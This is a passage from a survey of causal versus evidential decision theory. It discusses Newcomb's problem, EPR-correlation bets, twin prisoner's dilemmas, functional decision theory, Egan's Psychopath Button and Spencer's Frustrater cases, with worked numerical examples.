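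Williamson and Sandgren reply that the laws do not depend on her choice, so she should treat them as she treats the contents of the opaque box. If being right is worth 1 and being wrong 0, endorsing L has an expected value of 0.99 and denying it 0.01. They offer two ways to get this result. One is to evaluate counterfactuals using impossible scenarios, in which the past and the laws stay the same and she acts differently anyway. The other is to read the bet as a bet on the laws of the actual world, so the laws that would have held if she had acted differently do not matter.

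Cian Dorr takes a third approach, on which the laws would have been the same and the distant past slightly different. Williamson and Sandgren object that this moves the problem from the laws to the past. Suppose the scientist accepts determinism and is 99% confident that the universe was once in a certain state, H. On Dorr's approach she may deny H, for much the same reason that Lewis's account let her deny L.

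Keeping both the past and the laws fixed does not help Suzie, because Bet 1 is better than Bet 2 whether P is true or false. Williamson and Sandgren accept that Bet 1 is the wrong choice and add a further rule, *selective causal decision theory*. When the agent evaluates an option, she sets aside the hypotheses on which she knows that taking it would violate the laws, and rescales her credences in the rest so that they add up to 1:

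U(A) = Σ Cr(K | not D) × u(A & K)

Here D is the proposition that one of the hypotheses she has set aside is true. For Bet 1 she sets aside the hypothesis that P is true, which leaves a certain loss of $1. For Bet 2 she sets aside the hypothesis that P is false, which leaves a certain gain of $1. So she takes Bet 2.

The rule also handles a bet that costs you $10 if you take it and would pay $100 if you did not. If you are 80% confident that you will turn it down, and you hold fixed whether you will, the ordinary causal calculation values taking the bet at 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $10 = $78. The selective rule values it at −$10, the actual payoff to anyone who takes it.

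It is less clear that the selective rule is still causal. Suzie gives P no weight when she evaluates Bet 1 and full weight when she evaluates Bet 2, just as she would if she conditioned on her act. In Newcomb's problem, the rule's advice can depend on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. Suppose her disposition determines her choice and the predictor is right 90% of the time. If her only hypotheses are that the box is full and that it is empty, both options are compatible with both hypotheses, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. If her hypotheses also specify her disposition, then when she evaluates an option she must set aside the hypotheses on which she is disposed to choose the other one. One-boxing is then worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, the same as on the evidential theory.

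A defender could insist on the coarser division, since the agent's disposition makes no difference to what her act would bring about. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon reports that Williamson and Sandgren hope to recommend two-boxing in every Newcomb problem, but doubts that their theory can do so. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Adam Elga argues more generally that if a decision theory evaluates an option by supposing that the agent takes it, it cannot require her both to affirm a well-supported deterministic theory and to take both boxes.

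In *Decision, causality, and predetermination*, Boris Kment thinks that Newcomb cases support causal decision theory and Ahmed's cases support evidential decision theory, so a new account is needed to get both right. On his account, an agent evaluates an option by assuming that it is compatible with everything her decision does not affect. If Suzie assumes that Bet 1 is compatible with the actual past and laws, she must assume that P is false, so Bet 1 loses her $1. Kment's account therefore lets Suzie rely on a correlation between her act and the past that her act does not produce.

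### Entangled particles

In one quantum experiment, a source sends two entangled particles to two distant receivers. Each receiver has a switch with three settings and displays "yes" or "no". Each reading on its own is equally likely to be yes or no. The two readings always match when both switches are on the same setting, but only 25% of the time when the settings differ.

An ordinary common cause cannot explain these results. Suppose both particles left the source with the same instructions, which fixed a reading for each of the three settings. Only two readings are possible, so whatever the instructions were, at least two of the settings would give the same reading. If the experimenters chose the settings at random, the readings would therefore match at least a third of the time when the settings differed, but in fact they match only a quarter of the time. This argument is a simple form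 of a theorem that the physicist John Bell proved in 1964.

There are three ways to avoid the contradiction. One can suppose that the particles' instructions are correlated with the settings the experimenters will choose, that one reading depends on the other, or that a reading depends on the distant switch. Each kind of dependence might be causal, but some philosophers and physicists regard it as a brute correlation with no cause. *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations* (Ahmed and Caulton 2014) argues that anyone who accepts one of these uncaused correlations has strong reason to reject causal decision theory, because the theory recommends betting against the statistics. Ahmed and Caulton extend the argument to anyone who gives such a hypothesis any credence, but concede that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics does not raise the problem.

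Schwarz describes one of these bets in *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)*. You choose two different settings and then bet on whether the readings will match. A winning bet pays $2 if you bet on a match and $1 if you bet on a mismatch. Going by the statistics, betting on a match is worth 0.25 × $2 = $0.50 and betting on a mismatch is worth 0.75 × $1 = $0.75, so you should bet on a mismatch.

A causal theorist might go wrong by using chances that reflect only causal influence. If she believes that neither receiver influences the other, she would treat their readings as independent.

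1. Let x and y be the chances of "yes" at the two receivers when both are on the same setting. The readings are certain to match only if xy + (1 − x)(1 − y) = 1, which requires x and y to be both 0 or both 1.
2. The chance of "yes" at each setting is therefore 0 or 1, as if the particles carried instructions. The readings must then match on at least one of the three pairs of different settings, though she may not know which.
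3. Her credences in a match on the three pairs therefore add up to at least 1. If the smallest is m, the other two add up to at least 1 − m, so the largest is at least half of that.
4. Her best bet on a match pays $2 and is worth at least 1 − m dollars. Her best bet on a mismatch is worth exactly 1 − m dollars. She may therefore bet on a match.

Schwarz objects that Bell refuted these same independence assumptions. Ahmed and Caulton answer in a note that the chances relevant to causal decision theory concern what an act tends to cause on a single occasion, and need not equal long-run frequencies. They point out that causal theorists already say something similar about Newcomb's problem, where choices and forecasts are correlated over many cases, but the forecast is independent of the choice in each case. Schwarz doubts that any coherent notion of chance measures causal influence. Suppose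 the experiment is over, both switches were on the same setting, and you can still bet on whether the readings match. Your bet doesn't influence the readings, but it would be absurd to conclude that the chance of a match is only one half.

In *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper argue that someone who believes in a brute dependence between the readings at the two receivers would reject the assumption that the readings are independent. They also argue that causal decision theory was never about causation in any deep metaphysical sense, and that agents who follow it should use all lawlike correlations, including uncaused ones. Glynn and Kroedel (2015) doubt that Lewis's account of counterfactuals makes the readings causally related, so a causal decision theorist may need to rely on an uncaused correlation between them.

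Interventions offer some support for using these correlations. In the gene example, the correlation between smoking and cancer disappeared when a lottery decided who smoked. If a lottery sets the switches, the readings still match every time on the same setting and a quarter of the time on different settings. The choice of settings therefore makes a difference to whether the readings match, though it does not change the chances at either receiver alone. A correlation that survives randomization does not look merely evidential. This argument does not hold if the particles' instructions are correlated with the settings, because choosing the settings would then not be a true intervention, and the case would resemble Newcomb's problem. Koberinski and colleagues reply that a different theorem rules out the model that Ahmed and Caulton use for this hypothesis.

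The drawback of using all lawlike correlations is that Suzie would then use the one between her bet and the past, which is as lawlike as a correlation can be. She would take Bet 2, and by the same reasoning she would take one box when the laws guaranteed a correct forecast. Koberinski and colleagues recommend two-boxing in an ordinary Newcomb problem, where a personality test predicts the choice. To keep that advice and still use entanglement, they need to distinguish correlations that a causal explanation shows to be spurious from those that have no causal explanation. By that test, Suzie should ignore her correlation, because the past causes her choice and her choice does not affect the past.

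### The twin in the other cell

Shared reasoning can also link two choices. Suppose the other suspect in the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier is your psychological twin, who thinks as you do and makes the same choice as you 90% of the time. You should expect 1.9 years in prison if you stay silent (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10) and 4.5 years if you inform (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0), so evidential decision theory recommends silence. Causal decision theory recommends informing, because it saves you one year if your twin stays silent and five years if your twin informs.

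A causal theorist will say that your choice and your twin's have a common cause, such as a shared upbringing, and that the correlation between them is as spurious as the one between smoking and cancer. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes a version that fits this pattern less well. You can see that your twin is a program with the same source code as you, but you can find out what the code does only by making your decision. You already know the common cause, yet you still learn what your twin will do from your own choice. In the smoking case, once you know that someone carries the gene, whether she smokes is irrelevant to her risk of cancer.

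For example, you may know that two calculators have the same design without knowing what they will display for 31 × 47. Once you see 1,457 on one, you know what the other will display. You were missing the result of a calculation, not a fact about the machines' design.

Yudkowsky and Soares base *functional decision theory* on this kind of dependence. An agent who follows it asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best results, taking into account everything that runs that procedure. If your procedure produces silence, your twin's does too, so you should stay silent. In *Causal decision theories*, Yudkowsky contrasts this approach with causal decision theory, on which you imagine changing only your physical act and work out what would follow under the laws of physics. *Can you control the past?* goes further, arguing from the case of identical software twins that you can,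 in a sense, control events you have no causal interaction with.

MacDermott and colleagues use *mechanised* causal graphs to locate the disagreement. For each ordinary variable, these graphs add a second variable for the mechanism that determines how the first responds to its causes. The mechanism for a decision is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's rule to the mechanism for the predictor's forecast. Intervening on the agent's act therefore leaves the forecast unchanged, but intervening on the rule changes it, much as setting the decision situation did in Spohn's reflexive model.

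In the twin dilemma, the answer also depends on what it means to intervene on the rule. It could mean changing only your own copy of the program (the physical reading) or changing what the source code does wherever it runs (the logical reading).

| What you do in the calculation | Effect on your twin's expected choice | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on your act (evidential) | It matches yours | Stay silent |
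| Intervene on your act (causal) | None | Inform |
| Intervene on your rule, read physically | None | Inform |
| Intervene on your rule, read logically (functional) | It matches yours | Stay silent |

Functional decision theory therefore needs both to evaluate rules instead of acts and to use logical instead of physical dependence. MacDermott and colleagues describe it as a version of causal decision theory with these two changes.

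Functional decision theory also differs from evidential decision theory. Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if it predicts that you will take just one box on seeing it. Once you see the million, your choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there, so causal and evidential decision theory both recommend taking both boxes. Functional decision theory evaluates your rule for this situation without taking account of what you see. With a 99% reliable predictor, a rule of taking one box on seeing the million is worth about $990,000, and a rule of taking both is worth $11,000. The theory therefore recommends taking only the million and leaving the $1,000.

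Schwarz's objection to Dorr's approach also applies to functional decision theory. Suppose the past would have been better if you had acted differently, but not as a result of your act. Schwarz says we could not praise you for bringing about the better past, and asks why we should then think the act was any good. Similarly, even if you and your twin would both stay silent, your silence does not bring about your twin's. A functional theorist can answer that not every explanation is causal. For example, two calculators that multiply 31 by 47 both display 1,457 because that is the product. The critic will respond that neither calculator controls the product.

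The theory also has to settle which procedures count as the same, and people don't run identical code. *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* uses the example of an election in which one candidate has 50,220 votes and the other 50,833. One more vote would not change the outcome, but if 700 people who stayed at home had all reasoned as you did, a different result of that reasoning would have changed it. Whether you should vote then depends on how many people share your procedure, and it is hard to say when two people's reasons for staying at home are similar enough to count as the same procedure. An evidential theorist needs only a credence about how many others will act as she does.

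### Price's view of causation

Functional decision theory adds a second kind of dependence without changing the account of ordinary causation. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, proposes revising that account instead. He starts from a tension in Lewis's views. Lewis lets evidence from a trustworthy oracle override known chances when an agent forms her credences, but he does not let the same kind of evidence override causal facts when she chooses.

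Suppose you must press a red or a green button, neither of which affects a fair coin. You get $100 if the coin lands heads, plus $1 for pressing red however it lands. An oracle says that the coin will land heads if you press green and tails if you press red. If you go only by the coin's 50% chance of heads, you should expect $51 from pressing red and $50 from pressing green. If you trust the oracle, you should expect $1 from pressing red and $100 from pressing green. Lewis would let you trust the oracle about the coin, but his causal decision theory would still recommend red.

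Price borrows his remedy from Ned Hall's work on chance. Roughly, Hall suggests that if a crystal ball is reliable, the chances were unusual all along, and that rational credence never departs from chance. Price treats causation the same way. He defines beliefs about what an act causes as those that should govern how probable an agent takes the outcomes to be, given that she performs the act. If heads still depends on the green button for someone deciding which button to press, then pressing green is a strange way of causing heads. Causal and evidential decision theory then describe the same choices, with causal theory describing the objective side and evidential theory the subjective side.

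On this view, agents should take one box in the most supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem and do what causal theorists recommend in more realistic cases. If the tickle defence works for a smoker, her choice gives her no further evidence about her genes. The correlation then holds from an insurer's point of view but not from hers, so it is spurious. However long Suzie deliberates, her choice stays correlated with the past, and the choices of identical software twins stay correlated with each other. By Price's standard, neither correlation would be spurious, so Suzie should take Bet 2 and the twins should stay silent.

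Price expects both sides to suspect a verbal trick, since renaming a correlation cannot make an irrational act rational. Ahmed and Caulton raise a related difficulty. If an act can be a sign only of its effects, it is hard to see how evidential and causal decision theory could ever disagree, or what a distinctively causal formulation would add. They note that this may trouble only those who reject a Humean view of causation, on which causal facts consist entirely of patterns of events. Causal decision theory would still ignore every spurious correlation, but only because any correlation that ought to guide the agent would count as causal.

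Price's account still separates correlations that remain for the deliberating agent from those that only an onlooker would use, but it gives the agent's standpoint a great deal of authority. In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed (2018) argues that causal decision theory goes wrong because it gives her such a standpoint. After she has chosen, her choice becomes ordinary evidence for her later decisions. Ahmed uses this change to construct sequences of choices in which an agent who follows causal decision theory is certain to lose. If the smoker's choice became evidence about her genes only once she had made it, Price would have to explain why her view before choosing, but not her view afterwards, showed what her act could cause.

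## Is it ever right to act on a correlation that the act does not produce?

Price can allow an agent to act on the correlation between her choice and an oracle's report because he counts that correlation as causal. Philosophers who keep the ordinary notion of causation have to decide whether she may act on a correlation that her act does not produce.

### The case for ignoring it

Causal decision theorists usually argue from *dominance*. One option dominates another if it is better in every state that the agent's choice cannot affect. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes gets the agent $1,000 more than taking one, whether or not the million is there, so she doesn't need to know if it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an infallible predictor would not change this. Someone who took one box would be certain to get the million, but would still have gotten $1,000 more by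 taking both.

Medicine and public health rely on the same distinction between influence and correlation. Suppose a health authority bans smoking in the population of the gene example, where half the people smoke and smoking is harmless. Before the ban, 300 of every 1,000 people get cancer. Only 18% of abstainers do, so an official who treated the correlation as causal would expect 180 cases after the ban. There would still be 300, and 500 people would have given up a pleasure worth 10 to each. Researchers run randomized trials to avoid such mistakes.

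But this practice does not settle the dispute. An evidential theorist can also oppose the ban, because a universal ban gives no evidence about anyone's genes, and the probability of cancer given the ban is 30%. The two theories disagree only when a person decides for herself whether to smoke. A trial would show that abstaining won't lower her risk, but the causal theorist must also argue that this is all she needs to know about the link between smoking and cancer.

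Causal theorists object that acting on such a correlation would be "managing the news", a phrase they take from Lewis. As Gallow explains in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, the complaint is that evidential decision theory favours acts that bring good news even when they make the world worse than the alternatives would. A woman who abstains from smoking gives up a pleasure just to become more confident that she lacks the gene.

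An agent who follows evidential decision theory may even pay to avoid information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2024 proof by Nielsen that only causal decision theory respects the value of information. Newcomb's problem shows how evidential decision theory can fail to do so. Suppose the agent can look inside the opaque box for free before she chooses. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and a 99% reliable predictor will probably have foreseen that, so she expects $11,000. If she doesn't look, she can take one box and expect $990,000. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends paying up to $979,000 not to look.

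### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers reply by asking why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so rational. With the same predictor, people who take one box win $990,000 on average and people who take both win $11,000. This difference accounts for much of the appeal of Papineau's remark that the evidential rule seems to need no further justification, since people who do what makes good results most probable tend to get good results.

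Causal theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that among people whose boxes have the same contents, two-boxers are always $1,000 ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this answer with *conditional rationality*, which evaluates an act given the agent's circumstances, even if she is in them because she failed to prepare. Before the prediction, a fully rational person would have cultivated a disposition to take one box. Someone who did not can still choose rationally by taking both.

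Average winnings are certainly an unreliable guide in other cases. In the gene example, abstainers average −18 and smokers −32, yet most evidential theorists think the agent should smoke. They can explain this with the tickle defence, since smokers do better than abstainers among people who feel the same urge. But in Newcomb's problem, one-boxers can win more even among people with the same inclinations. The remaining dispute is over whom the agent should compare herself with. One-boxers compare her with people who have the same evidence, because she cannot tell what is in her box, while two-boxers compare her with people whose box has the same contents as hers, because she cannot change those contents.

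The causal reply is less convincing when the agent could have avoided a loss. Suzie, who bets on the distant past, loses a dollar that she could have won, and no predictor is handing out rewards. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents two scenarios in which a causal agent voluntarily loses money. In the first, a single choice has an expected loss. The second extends the first to a *diachronic Dutch book*, a series of choices over time that together guarantee a loss.

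In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer (2021) discusses a simple case of guaranteed loss, adapted from Ahmed. A transparent box holds $10. An opaque box holds $50 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and a $50 debt if it expected her to take both. After choosing, but before looking, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. She can risk $75 to win $25 if it was right, or risk $25 to win $75 if it was wrong.

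| | Opaque box holds $50 | Opaque box holds a $50 debt |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box, bet on a right forecast | $75 | −$125 |
| Take the opaque box, bet on a wrong forecast | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet on a right forecast | −$15 | −$15 |
| Take both, bet on a wrong forecast | $135 | −$65 |

Suppose the predictor is 90% reliable. Once she has chosen, any sensible theory recommends betting that the forecast was right, and she can foresee making that bet. If she thinks the $50 and the debt are equally likely, taking only the opaque box is worth 0.5 × $75 − 0.5 × $125 = −$25, and taking both is worth −$15. So she takes both and is certain to lose $15, although another pair of choices would have guaranteed her a gain of $25.

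Spencer rejects causal decision theory but does not think this case refutes it. He treats the agent before her first choice and the agent after it as two players in a game. Each chooses rationally given her own credences, but together they do badly, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### The Psychopath Button

In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, a draft he published in 2007, Egan (2005) accepts the complaints about managing the news that had made him a causal theorist. But he argues that causal decision theory makes irrational recommendations of its own, and that they come from the same mechanism that gives the right answer in the smoking case.

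In Andy Egan's best-known example, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die. He thinks he is probably not a psychopath, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Pressing it doesn't turn anyone into a psychopath.

Suppose Paul's credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05, but 0.9 given that he presses. These are the values of his options.

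| | He is not a psychopath | He is a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 10 | −100 |
| Don't press | 0 | 0 |

Causal decision theory weights the columns by Paul's unconditional credences, so pressing is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5, and he should press. Conditioning on the act gives 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89, so he should not press. Egan thinks pressing is obviously irrational. If Paul decides to press, he should be confident that he is about to kill himself.

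The correlation between pressing and psychopathy is as spurious as the one between smoking and the gene. But the gene raises a woman's risk of cancer whether or not she smokes, while being a psychopath harms Paul only if he presses. Pressing is therefore evidence about what pressing will cause. Egan argues that causal theorists confuse their slogan with their formula. The slogan is to do what you expect to bring about the best results. The formula evaluates every option using the agent's initial beliefs about what would cause what, even if taking one of the options would give her good reason to revise them.

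Egan's Murder Lesion separates the two in the same way. Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. She values a hit at 10, a miss at −10 and not shooting at 0. She has practised, and Alfred is a large, slow target. But a brain lesion causes people both to attempt murder and to aim badly at the critical moment, and most people who shoot have it.

Suppose, for example, that 20% of people like Mary have the lesion. Of those, 80% shoot, but they hit only 10% of the time. Of the others, 5% shoot, and they hit 90% of the time. Her credence that she would hit if she shot is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74, so shooting has a value of 4.8 under causal decision theory, which recommends it. But 80% of those who shoot have the lesion, so only 26% of shots hit, and the value of shooting is −4.8 if she conditions on shooting. Egan reports that some people have no clear intuition that Mary would be irrational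 to shoot, whereas almost everyone thinks Paul would be irrational to press, and one successful example is enough for his argument.

Interventions do not help with either case. Intervening on Mary's decision to shoot deletes the arrow from the lesion to that decision, so her probability of having the lesion returns to 20% and shooting is worth 4.8.

Stern's 2017 theory has the same difficulty. It can use one causal hypothesis on which pressing would kill Paul, weighted at 0.05, and another on which it would not, weighted at 0.95, so it recommends that Paul press. The theory screens out the evidence that pressing gives him for the deadly hypothesis. In Schwarz's example, where the chances were either 0.9 or 0.1, screening out a link between act and hypothesis stopped the agent from paying for a useless substance. Egan objects that such a link should sometimes count.

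Stern's later, generalized theory gives different advice depending on how Paul sets up his model. If he includes psychopathy as a variable that influences his intention, his intention is evidence about whether he is a psychopath, and pressing has a value of −89. If he represents the same uncertainty as two causal hypotheses, pressing has a value of 4.5. Whether he ought to press should not depend on which model he chooses.

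### Should Paul press after all?

Timothy Luke Williamson, co-author of *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, defends pressing the button, as causal decision theory advises. *Smokers and psychos* argues that if causal decision theory is right about Newcomb's problem, it is right about Egan's cases too. The challenge for anyone who takes both boxes but doesn't press the button is to explain how the cases differ, since in each the agent's choice is evidence about something she cannot affect.

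Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce defend causal decision theory by denying that Paul should act on his initial credences. If his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05 overall and 0.9 given that he presses, his credence that he will press can be at most about 0.056. Otherwise, his credence that he is a psychopath who will press would already exceed 0.05. So he can't consistently keep these credences once he concludes that he will press.

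Suppose his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01 given that he does not press. He must then start out about 4.5% confident that he will press. The causal formula favours pressing, so he becomes more inclined to press. If his confidence that he will press reaches 50%, his credence that he is a psychopath rises to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.455. Pressing is then worth about −40, so he becomes less inclined to press.

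He settles when both options have the same value. Pressing is worth 0, the same as not pressing, when his credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11, since 10/11 × 10 = 1/11 × 100. With these numbers, his credence that he will press is then also 1/11, or about 9%. If he becomes more confident that he will take one option, the other becomes more attractive.

On Arntzenius's view, deliberation can end there in a *mixed* decision, in which Paul partly inclines to each option. By the formula, this is no better than a definite choice, since a mixture of two options that are each worth 0 is also worth 0. Joyce supports the same process because he thinks Paul should use all the freely available evidence about what his act would cause, including his own inclinations. Once Paul's credences have settled, he may choose either option.

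Deliberation therefore removes the requirement to press but still permits pressing, whereas Egan's readers wanted it prohibited. Even in his balanced state, Paul should be 90% confident that he will die, given that he presses.

Schwarz says that the button case involves an easily overlooked connection between rational choice and rational credence. If Paul knows that he always follows the causal formula, he can work out what it recommends and so what he will do. He should then treat this as evidence about himself. The figure of 4.5 applies to someone who hasn't yet considered that evidence. But Egan's objection remains, because a theory should also be able to advise an agent who is unsure how he makes decisions.

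### Which news should count?

An act can be evidence about how good the world is regardless of the act, or about how much good the act will do. The woman's abstaining from smoking is evidence only about a risk she already runs, whereas Paul's pressing the button is evidence about what pressing will do to him. One could ignore the first kind of evidence and use the second, and Gallow proposes revising causal decision theory along these lines.

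A simple rule for two options would be to calculate how much better or worse each is than the other, using the agent's credences conditional on taking it, and to choose the option with the higher result. Smoking is better than abstaining by 10 whether or not the agent has the gene, so she smokes. Taking both boxes is better than taking one by $1,000, so she takes both. Given that Paul presses, pressing is worse than not pressing by 89. Given that he doesn't press, his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01, so pressing would have been better by 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. Each option is worse than the other on the assumption that he takes it, but pressing is worse by ten times as much, so he should not press.

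This rule matches common intuitions about all three cases, but the Murder Lesion shows that it doesn't always match Egan's view. Given that Mary shoots, shooting is worse by 4.8. Given that she doesn't, she has only a 5% chance of having the lesion, and shooting would have been better by 7.2, so with these numbers the rule recommends shooting.

Putting conditional credences into Lewis's formula would overcorrect. Each dependency hypothesis would then be weighted by the agent's credence in it given that she takes the option, and Egan's own formulas show that this is evidential decision theory. The agent would not press the button, but she would also take one box. Mohajeri (2023), in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory*, makes a related criticism of an attempt to save the causal theory by conditioning.

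*Egan and Agents* starts from evidential decision theory and looks for the cases in which it misleads. In Newcomb cases, it replaces the agent's conditional credences with fictive ones that are equal for all her options. It is hard to say where any such rule should stop applying. Suppose non-carriers of the smoking gene find smoking very slightly unpleasant. Smoking then no longer dominates abstaining, but it would be strange if the correlation between smoking and cancer suddenly became a reason to abstain. A rule that uses only the evidence an act gives about its own effects avoids this sudden change, because it never counts the cancer that the gene would cause anyway.

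MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, explains the contrast without changing either theory. He argues that the contrasting intuitions make sense if an agent who is unsure which decision theory is correct should take that uncertainty into account, though he does not try to establish that she should. She could, for instance, weight each theory's values by her credence in it, assuming that the values are comparable. Causal decision theory favours smoking by 10 and the evidential theory favours abstaining by 14, so she should smoke if she is more than 14/24, or about 58%, confident in the causal theory. She should press the button only if that confidence is above 89/93.5, or about 95%. Someone who is 80% confident would therefore smoke but not press the button. MacAskill also argues that this view, if correct, provides new arguments for preferring the causal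 theory.

### Is a guaranteed $40 worth more than $35?

Disputes about Egan's cases tend to end in a clash of intuitions, so Spencer argues from a general principle instead. A decision *guarantees* an amount if the agent knows that a particular option would yield it, and *forces* an amount if she knows that every option would. Spencer's *Guaranteed Principle* says that a rational agent who cares only about money, and values each dollar equally, always prefers a decision that guarantees a larger amount to one that forces a smaller amount. The reason is that extra options never make a decision worse for someone who will choose rationally among them.

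In his main example, which he first described with Ian Wells, an agent can take box A, box B or an envelope that holds $40. A reliable predictor called the Frustrater has put $100 in box B if it expected her to take A, and in A if it expected her to take B. If it expected her to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. The boxes always hold $100 between them, so their causal expected values add up to $100. At least one box therefore has an expected value of $50 or more, which exceeds the envelope's $40, so causal decision theory never recommends the envelope.

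Now suppose she must first choose between two rooms. She gets $35 in Room 1 and faces the Frustrater in Room 2. She can guarantee herself $40 in Room 2, so by Spencer's principle she should prefer it. But if she knows she always follows causal decision theory, she expects to take a box that is probably empty. Room 2 is then worth almost nothing to her if the Frustrater is nearly perfect, and Spencer calculates that it might be worth $26 if the Frustrater is less accurate. Both are less than $35, so she chooses Room 1.

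Spencer thinks that if someone expects to choose badly in Room 2, her mistake is her disposition to choose a box there, not her choice of Room 1, because a rational agent never needs to protect herself from her own future choices. He considers whether she could avoid the problem by choosing a whole plan, such as entering Room 2 and taking A, which causal decision theory would prefer to Room 1. But he denies that she can choose both acts at once, since all she can do now is pick a room. Causal theorists could instead have her evaluate her future acts in the same way as her present ones. That would remove the conflict in this example, but she might still violate the principle in others.

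Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, points to the assumption that the agent is neutral about risk. A risk-averse causal agent who thinks each box is equally likely to hold the $100 can prefer the guaranteed $40 in the envelope. Causal theorists could therefore adopt risk aversion, or argue that risk aversion is irrational and so the intuition in favour of the envelope is mistaken. The first response abandons expected value as the measure of a risky option. It also seems to leave out part of the envelope's appeal, which is that the agent has good reason to expect any box she takes to be empty.

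Predictors like this are also a problem for the dominance argument. Suppose there is no envelope, and the Frustrater puts $100 in the box it expects you to leave. You can choose in the open, where its forecasts are right 90% of the time, or pay $5 to choose behind a screen, where they are right half the time. Wherever the money is, taking a given box in the open leaves you $5 better off than taking the same box behind the screen. But people who choose in the open average $10, compared with $45 after the fee for people behind the screen. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells argue that the causal dominance principle is false. They still recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but they base this on a different principle, which links rational choice to guidance and to maximizing actual value.

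### When it is best to do nothing

*Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend 2022) defends causal decision theory with examples that have no predictors or lesions. Suppose your computer works well but occasionally freezes, there is no repair shop nearby and you know nothing about computers. You should leave it alone. Vassend thinks this is because leaving it alone will not change how likely it is to work, while tinkering will make it less likely to work.

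Vassend's more detailed example is a system that works when a part X matches a background condition U. To add some numbers, suppose U is equally likely to be in either of two states and X normally adjusts to match it 90% of the time. In a causal model, leaving the system alone changes neither the graph nor the probabilities, so the system still works 90% of the time. Forcing X into a fixed position deletes the arrow from U to X, so the two match, and the system works, only 50% of the time. Both of his claims are true.

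Evidential decision theory ordinarily cannot accept both if it measures an act's influence by the difference between conditional and unconditional probability. The agent's overall credence that the system will work is a weighted average of her credences given each option. If she is 80% confident that she will leave it alone, that average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Leaving it alone therefore raises the probability from 82% to 90%, although she has done nothing to the system.

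Vassend's proof of the general result does not assume that agents assign probabilities to their own acts, only that some assignment would fit their other credences. However, the proof multiplies a strict inequality by the probability of each interfering act, so it works only if at least one of these acts has a positive probability. If the assignment gives leaving the system alone a probability of 1, both claims can be true. Vassend could close this gap by requiring agents to give a positive probability to every option they are considering.

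A more serious objection is that evidential decision theory still gives the right advice, since 90% is better than 50%. Vassend replies that the agent can no longer base her overall credence on the computer's record. If the computer has frozen about once every three weeks, she would naturally be two thirds confident that it will work next week. But an evidential theorist who thinks there is a 20% chance that she will tinker, and that tinkering would halve the probability that the computer works, should be only 60% confident.

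But 60% seems to be the right credence for someone who might tinker with the computer. She can still use two thirds as her credence conditional on leaving it alone. Vassend would say that she gets this figure by considering the computer apart from her own choices, which is causal reasoning. If evidential theorists may use any causal reasoning they like to set their conditional probabilities, he argues, their theory no longer differs from its rival. His examples therefore support using causal models in decisions. But they don't involve a choice that is evidence of something it cannot affect, so they don't settle whether Paul should ignore what pressing would reveal.

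### Three tests of a recommendation

Pruss (2010), in *Causal decision theory and determinism*, suggests an ideal that causal and evidential decision theorists could both try to approximate: choose the option that is better under the true dependency hypothesis. A friend who knew that hypothesis could tell you what to do. Without one, you have to estimate how much better one option is than the other, not just which is more likely to be better. If A has a 51% chance of being better by 1 and a 49% chance of being worse by 1,000, you should choose B. On this view, causal and evidential decision theory are two methods of estimating the difference, and Pruss thinks medical Newcomb cases show that the evidential method doesn't always work.

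One way to test a recommendation is to ask what an informed friend would advise. Another is to check whether the recommended act is still better when people are assigned their acts at random. A third is to compare how people fare when they choose for themselves, which is the test behind the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument.

The table below applies these tests to what causal decision theory recommends. In Schwarz's example, people who decline the substance do better in any actual population, because only one of the two hypotheses can be true of that population. The button case is the only one of the four in which the friend's advice depends on what the friend knows. The friend would advise 95% of all people to press the button, but would advise 90% of the people who actually press it not to do so.

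| Case and causal advice | If a lottery assigns the act | If people decide for themselves | An informed friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking gene: smoke | Better by 10 | Worse by 14 | Agrees |
| Newcomb's problem: take both boxes | Better by $1,000 | Worse by $979,000 | Agrees |
| Schwarz's useless substance: decline it | Better by 10 | Better by 10 | Agrees |
| Psychopath Button: press | Better by 4.5 | Worse by 89 | Agrees only if you are not a psychopath |
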